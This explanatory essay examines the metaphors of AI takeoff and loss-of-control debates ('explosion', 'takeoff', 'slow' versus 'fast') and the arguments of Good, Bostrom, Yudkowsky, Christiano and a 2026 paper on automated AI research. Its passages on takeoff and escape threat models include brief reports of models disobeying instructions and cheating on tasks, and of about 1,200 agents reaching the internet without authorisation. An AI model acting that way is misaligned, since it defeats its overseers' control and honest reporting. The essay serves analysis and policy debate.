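# Metaphors and terminology in the debate on AI takeoff and loss of control

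## What a metaphor does in an argument about technology

Researchers, company executives and officials who argue about very capable artificial intelligence (AI) borrow many of their words from other fields. "Takeoff", for a period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, comes from aviation. "Criticality" comes from reactor physics, "breakout" from arms control, and "guardrails" from roads. "Escape" and "containment" come from prisons and laboratories. Many of these words reflect a fear of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. Much of what the words describe has not happened, or has happened only in part, so speakers often have no plain description to use instead. A listener who accepts that AI will "take off" may also accept, without noticing, that the change will begin at a particular moment.

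### Source, target and entailment

The standard account of how metaphor works comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. *Metaphors we live by* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003; first published in 1980) argues that metaphor belongs to thought and action as much as to language. On this view, people understand one kind of thing through another and then behave accordingly. Linguists now call the familiar field the source domain, and they call the thing understood through it the target.

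One of their examples is time, which English speakers spend, save, waste, budget and invest in other people. The source domain is money and the target is time. Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable, so anyone who talks this way also treats time as limited and valuable without having to say so. Lakoff and Johnson call these unstated consequences entailments. They point out that institutions such as hourly wages and yearly budgets depend on them, and that these institutions are recent in human history and not universal.

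Time is only partly like money. Someone who spends an afternoon on a repair that fails cannot get the afternoon back, and, as the book puts it, there are no time banks. People also overlook whatever does not fit the metaphor. English speakers describe arguments as wars, with positions to attack and defend, and in the heat of an argument they forget that their opponent is giving up time to try to reach mutual understanding. Lakoff and Johnson (1980) argued in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* that each metaphor hides more than it highlights, so people need several, often inconsistent metaphors to grasp anything abstract. For example, some English phrases describe ideas as plants and others describe them as money, which does not grow as plants do.

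It is less certain how much metaphors shape thought. Lakoff and Johnson worked mainly from lists of English expressions, which are better evidence of how people talk than of how they reason. Psychologists who later tested the theory got mixed results, and people may well process a worn-out metaphor as they would any other word. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people criticise metaphors and make jokes out of them, which they could hardly do if they could think only in metaphors. A modest version of the theory survives these doubts. It holds that a metaphor makes some inferences easy to draw and others easy to miss, which is enough to explain how an argument about technology can go wrong.

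### How analogies reach law and policy

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), collects evidence on what metaphors do in debates about technology. It lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a stochastic parrot, a weapon and the new electricity. Maas thinks these analogies matter because people choose them quickly, when few know the technology well, and because laws and institutions can then entrench the choice. He calls a metaphor "foundational" when it has settled so deeply into policy that people may no longer recognise it as a metaphor.

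He distinguishes five stages at which analogies have an effect. The first is invention. Engineers kept believing in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1, and some historians partly credit the description of such a car as a "computer on wheels". The second is the study of a technology's effects, because the way a technology is described determines which scholars study it; the comparison of software code with legal text drew in lawyers. The third is the setting of the regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines benefited from language that emphasized the injuries, while the phrase "killer robots" has helped the campaign against autonomous weapons less. The fourth is policymaking. Officials who think of an AI system as a product turn to product safety law, which does little about dangers that arise while a company is still developing the system.

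The fifth stage is legislation and the courts, where people routinely reason by analogy. Artists who sued the makers of image generators for copyright infringement called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Under the critics' description, training may be fair use or may fall outside copyright law.

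Two cases in the LawAI review show that metaphors can have different kinds of consequences. For over a decade the US military treated the internet and related systems as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas links this to a larger military role in cybersecurity, the creation of US Cyber Command, and the way lawyers have applied international law to cyber operations. The other case concerns Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects American online services from liability for what their users post. If judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, the company behind it may get some of that protection. If they decide that its output goes beyond search, the company may count as an "information content provider" and be liable for every false or unlawful statement the chatbot produces, which would make many chatbots much less profitable.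 In 2023 the Supreme Court heard two cases that could have clarified how Section 230 applies to recommendation algorithms, but its rulings did not settle the question.

The chatbot case is the stronger of the two because the comparison is part of the court's decision. A judge who rules on what a chatbot resembles also rules on who pays. American commanders may well have had other reasons to want a cyber command, and there is no way to test what would have happened if a different word had been used. Maas acknowledges that wording has limited influence, citing an experiment on metaphors for crime in which it shifted opinion but did not overturn the majority view.

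Wording can also fail after it has entered a statute or treaty. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal term no longer matches its purpose. For example, the Outer Space Treaty banned states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later had a system that could position such weapons in space without technically violating the ban.

Maas doubts that there is a correct metaphor for AI, and holds that a metaphor can be more or less suitable but in some sense never wrong. That is reasonable for a metaphor as a whole, but a single implication of it can be false. For example, the metaphor of time as money implies that time can be deposited in a bank, which it can't. People can therefore check a metaphor against the facts by checking its implications.

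### Wishful mnemonics

Computer scientists have long argued among themselves about using words taken from the human mind. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic, in programming, is a name that reminds people what a piece of code is for, and McDermott called it wishful when it describes what the programmer hopes the code does. His example was a researcher who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes what still needs to be proved. Such a researcher, he wrote, "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone, including the researcher, came to believe that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

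Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to the names of tests. Researchers had called one benchmark a "reading comprehension" dataset and another a "general language understanding" evaluation. When programs beat the human scores, newspapers reported that computers were getting better than people at reading, although the tests covered only narrow versions of the skill and a program could often pass by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Mitchell argued that even if experts know such words are shorthand, the public and the press do not, and the shorthand can shape the experts' own thinking too. Language models have changed a great deal since 2021, and a name that overstated their abilities then may overstate them less now. McDermott's method of covering up the name and looking at the performance is still the way to find out.

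Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, applied McDermott's passage to current usage. They object to verbs of thought, such as "understand" and "recognise", and to words for mental failure, such as "ignore", because a system that can ignore something could presumably have paid attention to it. They object to "asked", "told" and "lied", which imply that the system is a conversation partner who means something by its words. They also object to sentences that present the system as the one acting. "The model creates realistic video" leaves out the person who wanted a video, and "AI systems need more and more power every year" leaves out the companies that build and run them. Bender and Inie recommend saying what people use a system to do, and asking what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at".

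Their case rests on two separate claims. The first is that these systems are probabilistic automation, fundamentally unlike human cognition. Readers who disagree will not be persuaded by advice that assumes it. The second is that describing machines as agents excuses the people behind them, which does not depend on any theory of mind. This claim has some support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, reports a finding by Petersen and Almor that describing AI as an agent or as an instrument influences how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. But when a program takes a step that its operator neither ordered nor foresaw, the recommended wording, which makes the operator the subject of the sentence, can mislead as badly as wording that makes the program the subject.

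### The reply that every technical word is a metaphor

Defenders of the usual vocabulary can easily reply that other technical fields use metaphors too. Electricians speak of "current", a word for moving water, and computers have "memory" and catch "viruses". Lakoff and Johnson observed that the "high" in "high-energy particles" rests on the everyday metaphor that more is up, and they suspected that the concepts of scientific theories are often, perhaps always, metaphorical. Metaphor is especially entrenched in AI research. *AnthroScore* (2024), which introduced a computational measure of human-like language in texts, found "learn" to be among the typical verbs. It described the field as caught in a double bind, because metaphors drawn from people cause misconceptions, but developers build language models to take instructions in human terms, and users often have to address them that way to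 get the best results.

The reply does refute any demand for a vocabulary without metaphors, but it leaves open whether a particular word misleads. The word "current" wrongly implies that electricity runs out of a cut wire as water runs out of a cut pipe, when cutting a wire normally stops the current. This does no damage because electricians have a definition of current and an instrument that measures it in amperes. According to *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point in 1985 when he argued that human-like terms can mislead if we lose control over their connotations.

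LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe how that control slips. Most words have several related senses, and they regard this polysemy as innocent and inevitable. It becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from the rich everyday sense of a word and can retreat to the narrow technical one when challenged. Their examples include a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, a technique for getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's title says that the technique "elicits reasoning", although the text leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning. On their account, polysemy can be strategic without any intention to deceive, as long as its effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it. Critics may find this charge too easy to bring, since almost any successful technical term would have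 such effects on somebody. It is still a sound warning about words that engineers, investors and legislators all use.

### Four basic terms

Four expressions come up constantly in debates on takeoff and loss of control, and all of them are partly figurative.

- Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help more. "Self" is the loose part, since the system that does the work and the improved system may be different ones, with human researchers in between.
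- A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. LawAI notes that "frontier" suggests danger and opportunity, and perhaps also a wild territory with little organised oversight.
- An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, for example by running code or using websites, without a person approving each one. In law and economics an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal; in everyday speech an agent simply acts.
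- A sandbox is a computing environment that should keep a program away from outside systems while people test it. The name comes from the playground, where the low sides hold in the sand and nobody expects them to hold in the child.

### Five questions, tried on the word "virus"

Maas ends his review with questions for policymakers about which features of AI a metaphor emphasizes, which it leaves out, what other metaphor was available, and what each implies for regulation. Disputes about takeoff and loss of control depend on a smaller set of implications, which five narrower questions can identify.

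- Does the word imply a threshold, a point past which the situation is different in kind?
- Does it imply a barrier, with an inside and an outside?
- Does it imply that the process can be reversed, or that it cannot?
- Who or what is the acting party?
- Does the word refer to something that people can measure?

The computer "virus" is a convenient test case because hardly anyone now disputes the term. In *Hacking Away at the Counterculture*, Ross describes how Robert Morris, a hacker at Cornell University, attacked the Internet in November 1988 with a program that infected an estimated six thousand computers across the United States. Specialists would call it a worm, because it spread without attaching itself to another program, but the press and the public called it a "virus".

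The idea of a threshold carries over well from medicine. An outbreak of disease grows when each case causes, on average, more than one further case, and the same arithmetic holds for programs that copy themselves. The idea of a barrier carries over less well, because infection suggests a body with natural defences, while a computer's weak points are mostly software mistakes that people can correct. The medical word can also make the damage sound too permanent, since technicians can wipe a machine and restore it from a backup more completely than a doctor can restore a patient. However, restoring the machine does not undo the theft of files.

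The word "virus" misleads about who is acting, because somebody wrote this program, whereas nobody writes the influenza virus. Ross begins with an attack "engineered" by Morris, but in his next sentence the virus infects the computers and Morris is no longer mentioned. People can count both infected machines and types of virus. Ross cites an industry association's count, in which the number of known viruses rose from seven to thirty during 1988, in what he calls an open season of "viral hysteria" in the media. Such a count depends on what the association chose to register as a separate virus, but it gives people who disagree about the danger something to check.

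## The origins and assumptions of "explosion" and "takeoff"

The hypothesis that AI could improve itself recursively and very quickly has two common names. "Intelligence explosion" comes from the 1960s, and "takeoff" became common some decades later. The terms imply different things about when the process starts, who directs it and whether anyone can stop it.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

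The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, introduced "explosion", the older of the two terms. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; dated 1965 by many later authors) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

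Good's conclusion that an explosion would follow also requires that the gains from one machine to the next do not shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 150. That machine builds one that scores 175, the next scores 187.5, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good required, but none of them ever reaches 200. Most of the later dispute is about this further premise, which Good did not argue for. His passage on the explosion takes up a few lines near the start of a paper of some fifty pages, most of which is about meaning, memory and groups of neurons that work together.

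Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and one of the best-known defenders of Good's hypothesis, quotes the passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* but stops just before this condition. The shortened quotation reads as a forecast that machines will surpass us. It omits the part where Good leaves open whether people will still be in charge, and the word "explosion" hardly suggests that this is an open question.

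### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its next name, "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted Good at length, including the condition. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or an equation stops working. Vinge used the word for a point past which our current methods of predicting the future would fail.

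Vinge's main argument, which also appears in *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, was an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals. He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Good had treated control as a condition that might or might not be met, but Vinge described the runaway itself as uncontrollable.

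The phrase "exponential runaway" also mixes two kinds of growth. A savings account at two per cent interest grows exponentially, and its growth never changes in kind. A quantity has to grow faster than exponentially to reach infinity at a definite date, as it would at a mathematical singularity. People who infer a coming singularity from an exponential curve therefore expect a threshold that the curve does not have.

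Vinge's word "singularity" soon came to cover incompatible claims. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online compilation, Yudkowsky separated three schools of thought about it in 2007. One followed Vinge and held that prediction breaks down. Another, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expected AI to follow smooth exponential curves, which would make it fairly predictable. Yudkowsky's own school expected a single AI system to improve itself very rapidly.

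### "Foom", and Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky's scenario became known as "hard takeoff" and "foom", a word that imitates the sound of something bursting into flame. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that one AI system could quickly become too capable for the rest of the world to control. He proposed recursive self-improvement as the cause, though he later suggested that a hard takeoff could happen without it.

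*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that Hanson argued machine intelligence could make the world economy double in size within months, although people often remember him as expecting AI to be slow. He expected this growth to come from software copies of human brains, and he compared it with earlier jumps to faster economic growth. He disputed the idea that one project, or a few, would get far ahead of everyone else. He preferred to think of AI as an input to the whole economy, somewhat like electricity, rather than as an invention that arrives at a particular moment.

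The language of takeoff makes the disagreement between them easy to miss. An aircraft is one object, and everyone not on board stays on the ground, so someone who asks when AI will take off is already picturing something like Yudkowsky's single system. Electricity, by contrast, spread through factories and homes over decades, with no particular day on which it took off. The engineer Eric Drexler made a related objection. He pointed out that technology already helps to improve technology, so self-improvement is a matter of degree, ranging from the whole world working on improving a system to a single system improving itself with hardly any help. On his account, "recursive self-improvement" can describe an entire industry as well as a single system.

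The economist W. W. Rostow used "take-off" in the 1950s, well before this debate, for the stage at which a country's growth becomes self-sustaining. Many AI researchers mean something close to this, but they may not have taken the word from him, since they could have borrowed it directly from aviation.

### Bostrom's clock and his equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "takeoff" to a wider public in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured takeoff by clock time, starting when a system is roughly as capable as a human and ending when it is vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought the length mattered because it determines who has time to respond. In a slow takeoff, governments could react and developers could test increasingly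 powerful systems, while in a fast one almost everything would depend on the project where it happened.

The scale leaves a gap between days and months. In a 2008 text, Yudkowsky forecast that self-improvement would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less" once it had passed a critical point, a range that falls partly into this gap. Some critics objected to measuring takeoff in clock time, because what matters is whether people can make the systems safe before the takeoff ends. But that is much harder to measure. The labels "slow" and "fast" led to a separate dispute.

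Bostrom also offered a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

Suppose that human researchers supply 10 units of optimization power and recalcitrance is 5. The system then gains 2 points of ability a year. Later, AI systems do most of the design work and total optimization power rises to 40. If recalcitrance is still 5, the system gains 8 points a year. But if researchers have used up the easy improvements and recalcitrance has risen to 20, the system gains only 2 points a year, as it did at the start. If recalcitrance has risen to 80, it gains half a point a year, despite having four times the original optimization power.

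In the case that worried Bostrom, a more capable system supplies more optimization power, which makes it more capable still. With constant recalcitrance, this produces exponential growth, and with falling recalcitrance, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, progress continues at a steady pace. The equation is useful for distinguishing these cases, but it can't show which one is real, because recalcitrance is effort divided by progress, and researchers can estimate it only from how much progress past effort produced.

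### The five questions put to both words

Both words imply a threshold. An explosive does nothing until something sets it off, and an aircraft is either on the ground or in the air. Takeoff also has a point of no return. Before each flight, pilots calculate a decision speed above which they continue even if an engine fails, because too little runway is left to stop. A listener who carries this over to AI will expect a moment after which it is safer to go on than to stop, but nothing in Good's or Bostrom's argument implies that. Self-improvement may have a threshold at which it begins to sustain itself, but a company could pass it without noticing. "Human level" is also an unclear starting point. Tobias Baumann, whose definitions are among those collected in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, argued that AI will probably pass people in some fields while it is still behind in others.

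Neither "explosion" nor "takeoff" implies much of a barrier. The words differ more on whether the process can be reversed. Nobody can stop an explosion halfway, whereas aircraft land all the time, so "takeoff" ought to sound less final than it does. At present, AI companies can stop. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026. It is unclear whether companies could still stop after handing most of their research to AI, and calling the process an explosion does not answer that question. Sceptics could also use the explosion metaphor, because explosions end when the fuel runs out. For AI, the fuel might be computing power or ideas that are easy to find.

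Both words also leave out the people involved. AI is said to "take off" without any mention of a pilot, and "explosion" implies at most a person who lit the fuse. In practice, executives decide how much computing power to devote to automated research and how closely their staff check it. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* makes this point by describing an explosion as far more probable if companies choose to risk automating AI research.

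Some definitions of an explosion would let people check afterwards, at least in principle, whether one had happened. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts defined it as a feedback loop in which AI automates most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. According to the Future of Life Institute, 53 per cent of the respondents thought this at least 50 per cent likely. A respondent could expect that speed-up, however, without expecting the runaway beyond control that Vinge described.

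### From Altman's takeoff to the paper of September 2026

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". By Bostrom's definition, this would mean that an AI system had already reached roughly human level. Altman offered no test of that, but pointed to scientists who were already more productive because of AI. He expected the change to feel gradual to the people living through it. He therefore used "takeoff" more loosely than Bostrom, in a sense compatible with much slower change than Yudkowsky had described.

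"Explosion" returned to prominence on September 28, 2026, when the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., 2026). The paper uses the term for an acceleration that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

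Their argument starts from how much AI research AI systems already do. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal R&D with only high-level supervision, compared with 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed tasks that would take its staff days. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. Once the systems match expert researchers, one company's existing computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. According to Dong Jing (董静), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, this assumes that such systems would cost about as much to run as today's. The larger workforce would then build better systems, which would enlarge the workforce further.

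Good did not account for how quickly the gains shrink, and the paper tries to estimate this from data. It measures the returns to research effort with a number, r, and the loop speeds up if r is above 1. Dong's central estimates, based on the history of three areas of AI research, are about 1.2 to 1.9. If returns of that size continued after full automation, progress could reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half. This would probably still be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, because the acceleration alone would last more than a year.

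The authors call the evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* (2026), and they do not claim that an explosion is inevitable or has already happened. Shortages of computing power and data, diminishing returns, and tasks that are hard to automate could all slow the loop. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) adds that training a large model takes three months or more, and that current models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks. However, the authors think the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point.

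The headlines were less cautious than the paper's title, which is a question beginning "What if". Qubit told Hungarian readers in its headline, *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), that leading AI researchers were warning of an unmanageable intelligence explosion, and Exame told Brazilians in its headline that the pace of AI could become uncontrollable. The paper does discuss loss of control, but as one possible result of an explosion. The Hungarian headline makes it a property of the explosion itself, as Vinge had done.

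The authors would have little to ask of governments if they thought an explosion was unmanageable. They ask for three kinds of action.

- Governments should find out how far companies have automated their research. Companies would have to report standard figures, and independent auditors would work inside them. Qubit compares these auditors with the inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator keeps at power stations.
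- Governments should develop ways to "steer and constrain" an explosion. The proposals include safety requirements, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, a means of shutting down dangerous experiments, and international agreements with tools for checking that others comply.
- Governments should prepare for the effects, with emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological incidents, disruption of the labour market and loss of control over AI systems.

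According to Exame, the authors also see a danger in such powers, because badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

The proposals fit the title badly, because nobody can steer an explosion or set a speed limit for one. They describe something closer to a vehicle or a reactor with control rods. Stan quotes the paper's warning that once an explosion begins "the window for action may close". This is a reason to prepare the controls early, and the word "explosion" helps convey the urgency, but it may also persuade some readers that controls would be useless. If an acceleration takes eighteen months, there is time to act during it, provided that someone has already built the controls.

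### Does the name assume the growth?

Defenders of the vocabulary can answer that it names a specific hypothesis about feedback. In a chemical explosive, heat from the reaction speeds up the reaction. In the hypothesis, more capable AI speeds up AI research, which makes AI more capable still. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* dismisses the "pyrotechnic" stories of science fiction but takes the mechanism behind them seriously. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* uses "takeoff" in an equally plain sense, for what happens once AI systems speed up AI research enough for the feedback to matter.

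Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) went further and denied that the hypothesis depends on exponential trends, or on any assumption that AI progress will accelerate. They compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets, which can come about by several paths and gather momentum once they begin. This answers critics who think the argument depends on extrapolating a trend, but the comparison is weaker as evidence that an explosion will happen. Biologists know that eyes evolved many times because they can examine the animals, whereas nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and whether one would gather momentum is the point in dispute.

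Eth and Davidson (2025) offer a better defence, based on data, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, which in their model makes the loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They measured effort by the number of human researchers, which leaves out the growth in computing power over the same years that may account for some of the progress. Still, their argument does not assume its conclusion, because the data could have shown the opposite.

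Critics have drawn the opposite conclusion from other data. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. By contrast, METR, which measures AI capabilities, guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, which summarises both sides, notes that METR relied on data that outsiders cannot see.

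The objection that "explosion" and "takeoff" assume what they should prove is strongest when the words combine several steps into one. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, complains that debates about fast takeoff often treat a jump in intelligence and the catastrophe after it as a single mechanism. He separates the steps. Someone has to create a superintelligent system, which must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, turn that knowledge into control over things in the world, and then misuse that control. Intelligence alone does not guarantee the later steps, because an AI system usually has to run experiments to invent a new technology, and experiments take time.

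Luuk tested the effect of that delay by simulating an agent that chooses hypotheses to test, one at a time. An agent with intelligence b picks the best available hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of the hypotheses are worth testing, its chance of a useful pick is b + (1 − b)p. When one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with b = 0.9 makes a useful pick 91 per cent of the time and an agent with b = 0.1 does so 19 per cent of the time, so the better agent is about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage cannot exceed nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare useful hypotheses become, and in the simulations it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a physical field, compared with 9.4 in a digital one, because each physical test took a hundred times as long.

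The ceiling comes from Luuk's definitions, which cap intelligence at b = 1 and do not allow a clever agent to invent a quicker test, though a real system might well do so. Luuk also concedes that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error, and much of AI research is digital. His argument is therefore stronger against Bostrom's timescale of "minutes, hours, or days" for a system that has to master the physical world than against the September 2026 paper, which is mainly about software.

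The word "explosion" has spread to slower processes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also discusses a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion". An industrial explosion would involve building factories, which takes much longer than copying a program, but the shared name makes all three sound equally sudden.

The explosion metaphor can also make everything before the explosion seem less important. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* questions whether discussions of AI safety should centre on this one event. The introduction to Naam's essay says that AI may soon surpass people at most tasks even if its progress never explodes. Some of the dangers have already arrived. Chan and colleagues say that no intelligence explosion had begun when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents reached the internet without authorisation.

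## The dispute over naming slow and fast takeoff

People who expect a takeoff usually describe it as slow or fast. To a newcomer, "slow takeoff" suggests that powerful AI is a long way off. Since 2018, however, forecasters have used the phrase to mean that AI will change the world a great deal before the most capable systems exist. Many who hold this view think the earlier changes also make those systems likely to arrive sooner. Forecasters call their estimates of the arrival date "timelines". Much of the argument over "slow" is about whether listeners can distinguish the speed of a takeoff from its date.

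### Christiano's two doublings

Bostrom had classified takeoffs by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries. AI Impacts regards his scale as roughly in line with common usage, but adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output instead. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. He called any other takeoff fast.

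At 3 per cent growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. The word "complete" is essential because if output doubles during 2032, it has also at least doubled over the four years from 2029 to 2032. Without that word, every growing economy would meet the definition. One early reader thought the definition was true of any growing economy until he realised that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins.

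The definition lets people check a forecast while there is still time to act on it. Suppose someone expects a slow takeoff in which the first one-year doubling happens in 2032. The four-year doubling then has to start by the beginning of 2028. If growth is still ordinary at the end of 2030, the forecaster will almost certainly have to give up either the date or the word "slow".

In the post *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and a slightly worse AGI would still have enormous effects. He expected AI that could raise economic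 growth to 50 per cent a year to come before AI that could raise it to 100 per cent, probably by some years. He held this view with moderate confidence and, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

In 2018, readers complained about the name "slow takeoff". One said it made him think of science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades, while Christiano was describing a few years of upheaval. Another had always taken the phrase to suggest that existing institutions would cope, and therefore that there was little to worry about. Someone in the same discussion proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

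### Yudkowsky's objection

In a section of his essay headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano concludes that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI affects the world more, and sooner. In his passage-by-passage comments on the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He replied that people who believed in slow takeoff usually expected large effects to come later, counting from the present. The effects came early only relative to when superintelligence comes within reach, and the two sides disagreed about when that would be. He thought an honest graph would show the slow curve beginning to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reaching the same height later.

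Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's description of his view. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff, growth would go from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky instead expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent until an AI system killed everyone. If the destruction of the solar system over a few days counted as a doubling of output, he was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come before it. A four-year doubling would require businesses and regulators to adopt AI on a vast scale, and he thought that law and bureaucracy would prevent this. He argued that governments could already raise output by allowing more houses, and that if they forbid people to build houses, they will forbid AI systems to build them too.

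Christiano and Yudkowsky made different comparisons when they discussed dates. Christiano compared gradual and sudden routes to the same technology, while Yudkowsky compared the people who expect each. Someone may expect gradual progress because AI seems hard to improve, which is also a reason to expect AGI late. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* separates the two comparisons. It argues that, for any given difficulty of building AGI, a gradual takeoff brings it sooner, but accepts that people who think AI is difficult may reasonably expect a takeoff that is both gradual and late. The author added the condition about difficulty to the title after a reader pointed out that one person can expect a sudden takeoff next week while another expects a gradual one after 2150.

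### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that AGI requires ten more years of research at today's pace.

On the smooth path, AI helps with the research from the beginning, and research speed doubles every two years. After t years, the speed is 2^(t/2) times today's. Adding up the progress made at each moment gives

progress after T years = (2 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/2) − 1) ≈ 2.885 × (2^(T/2) − 1)

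Ten years' worth of progress requires 2^(T/2) = 1 + 10 ÷ 2.885 ≈ 4.47, so T ≈ 4.3 years.

On the sharp path, researchers work at today's pace for eight years with no help from AI. AI then finishes the remaining two years' worth of work in four weeks, 26 times as fast. The total is about 8.1 years.

| Years from now | Progress on the smooth path | Progress on the sharp path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
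| 4 | 8.7 | 4 |
| 4.3 | 10 (goal) | 4.3 |
| 8 | – | 8 |
| 8.1 | – | 10 (goal) |

The last two years' worth of work takes about six months on the smooth path and four weeks on the sharp path. The sharp path is much faster in that sense, but it reaches the goal almost four years later.

The result depends on how much AI helps early on. If research speed on the smooth path doubled only every ten years, the goal would be 7.6 years away. If it doubled every fifteen years, the goal would be 8.2 years away, which is later than on the sharp path. The result also depends on both paths requiring the same amount of work. Someone who expects smooth progress because AI is hard to build might think the goal requires fifty years of research at today's pace. Reaching it would then take 8.4 years even if research speed doubled every two years. This is the case Yudkowsky had in mind. "Slow means sooner" is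 therefore true only under certain conditions, which the words "slow" and "fast" don't convey.

### Arnold's case for "smooth" and "sharp"

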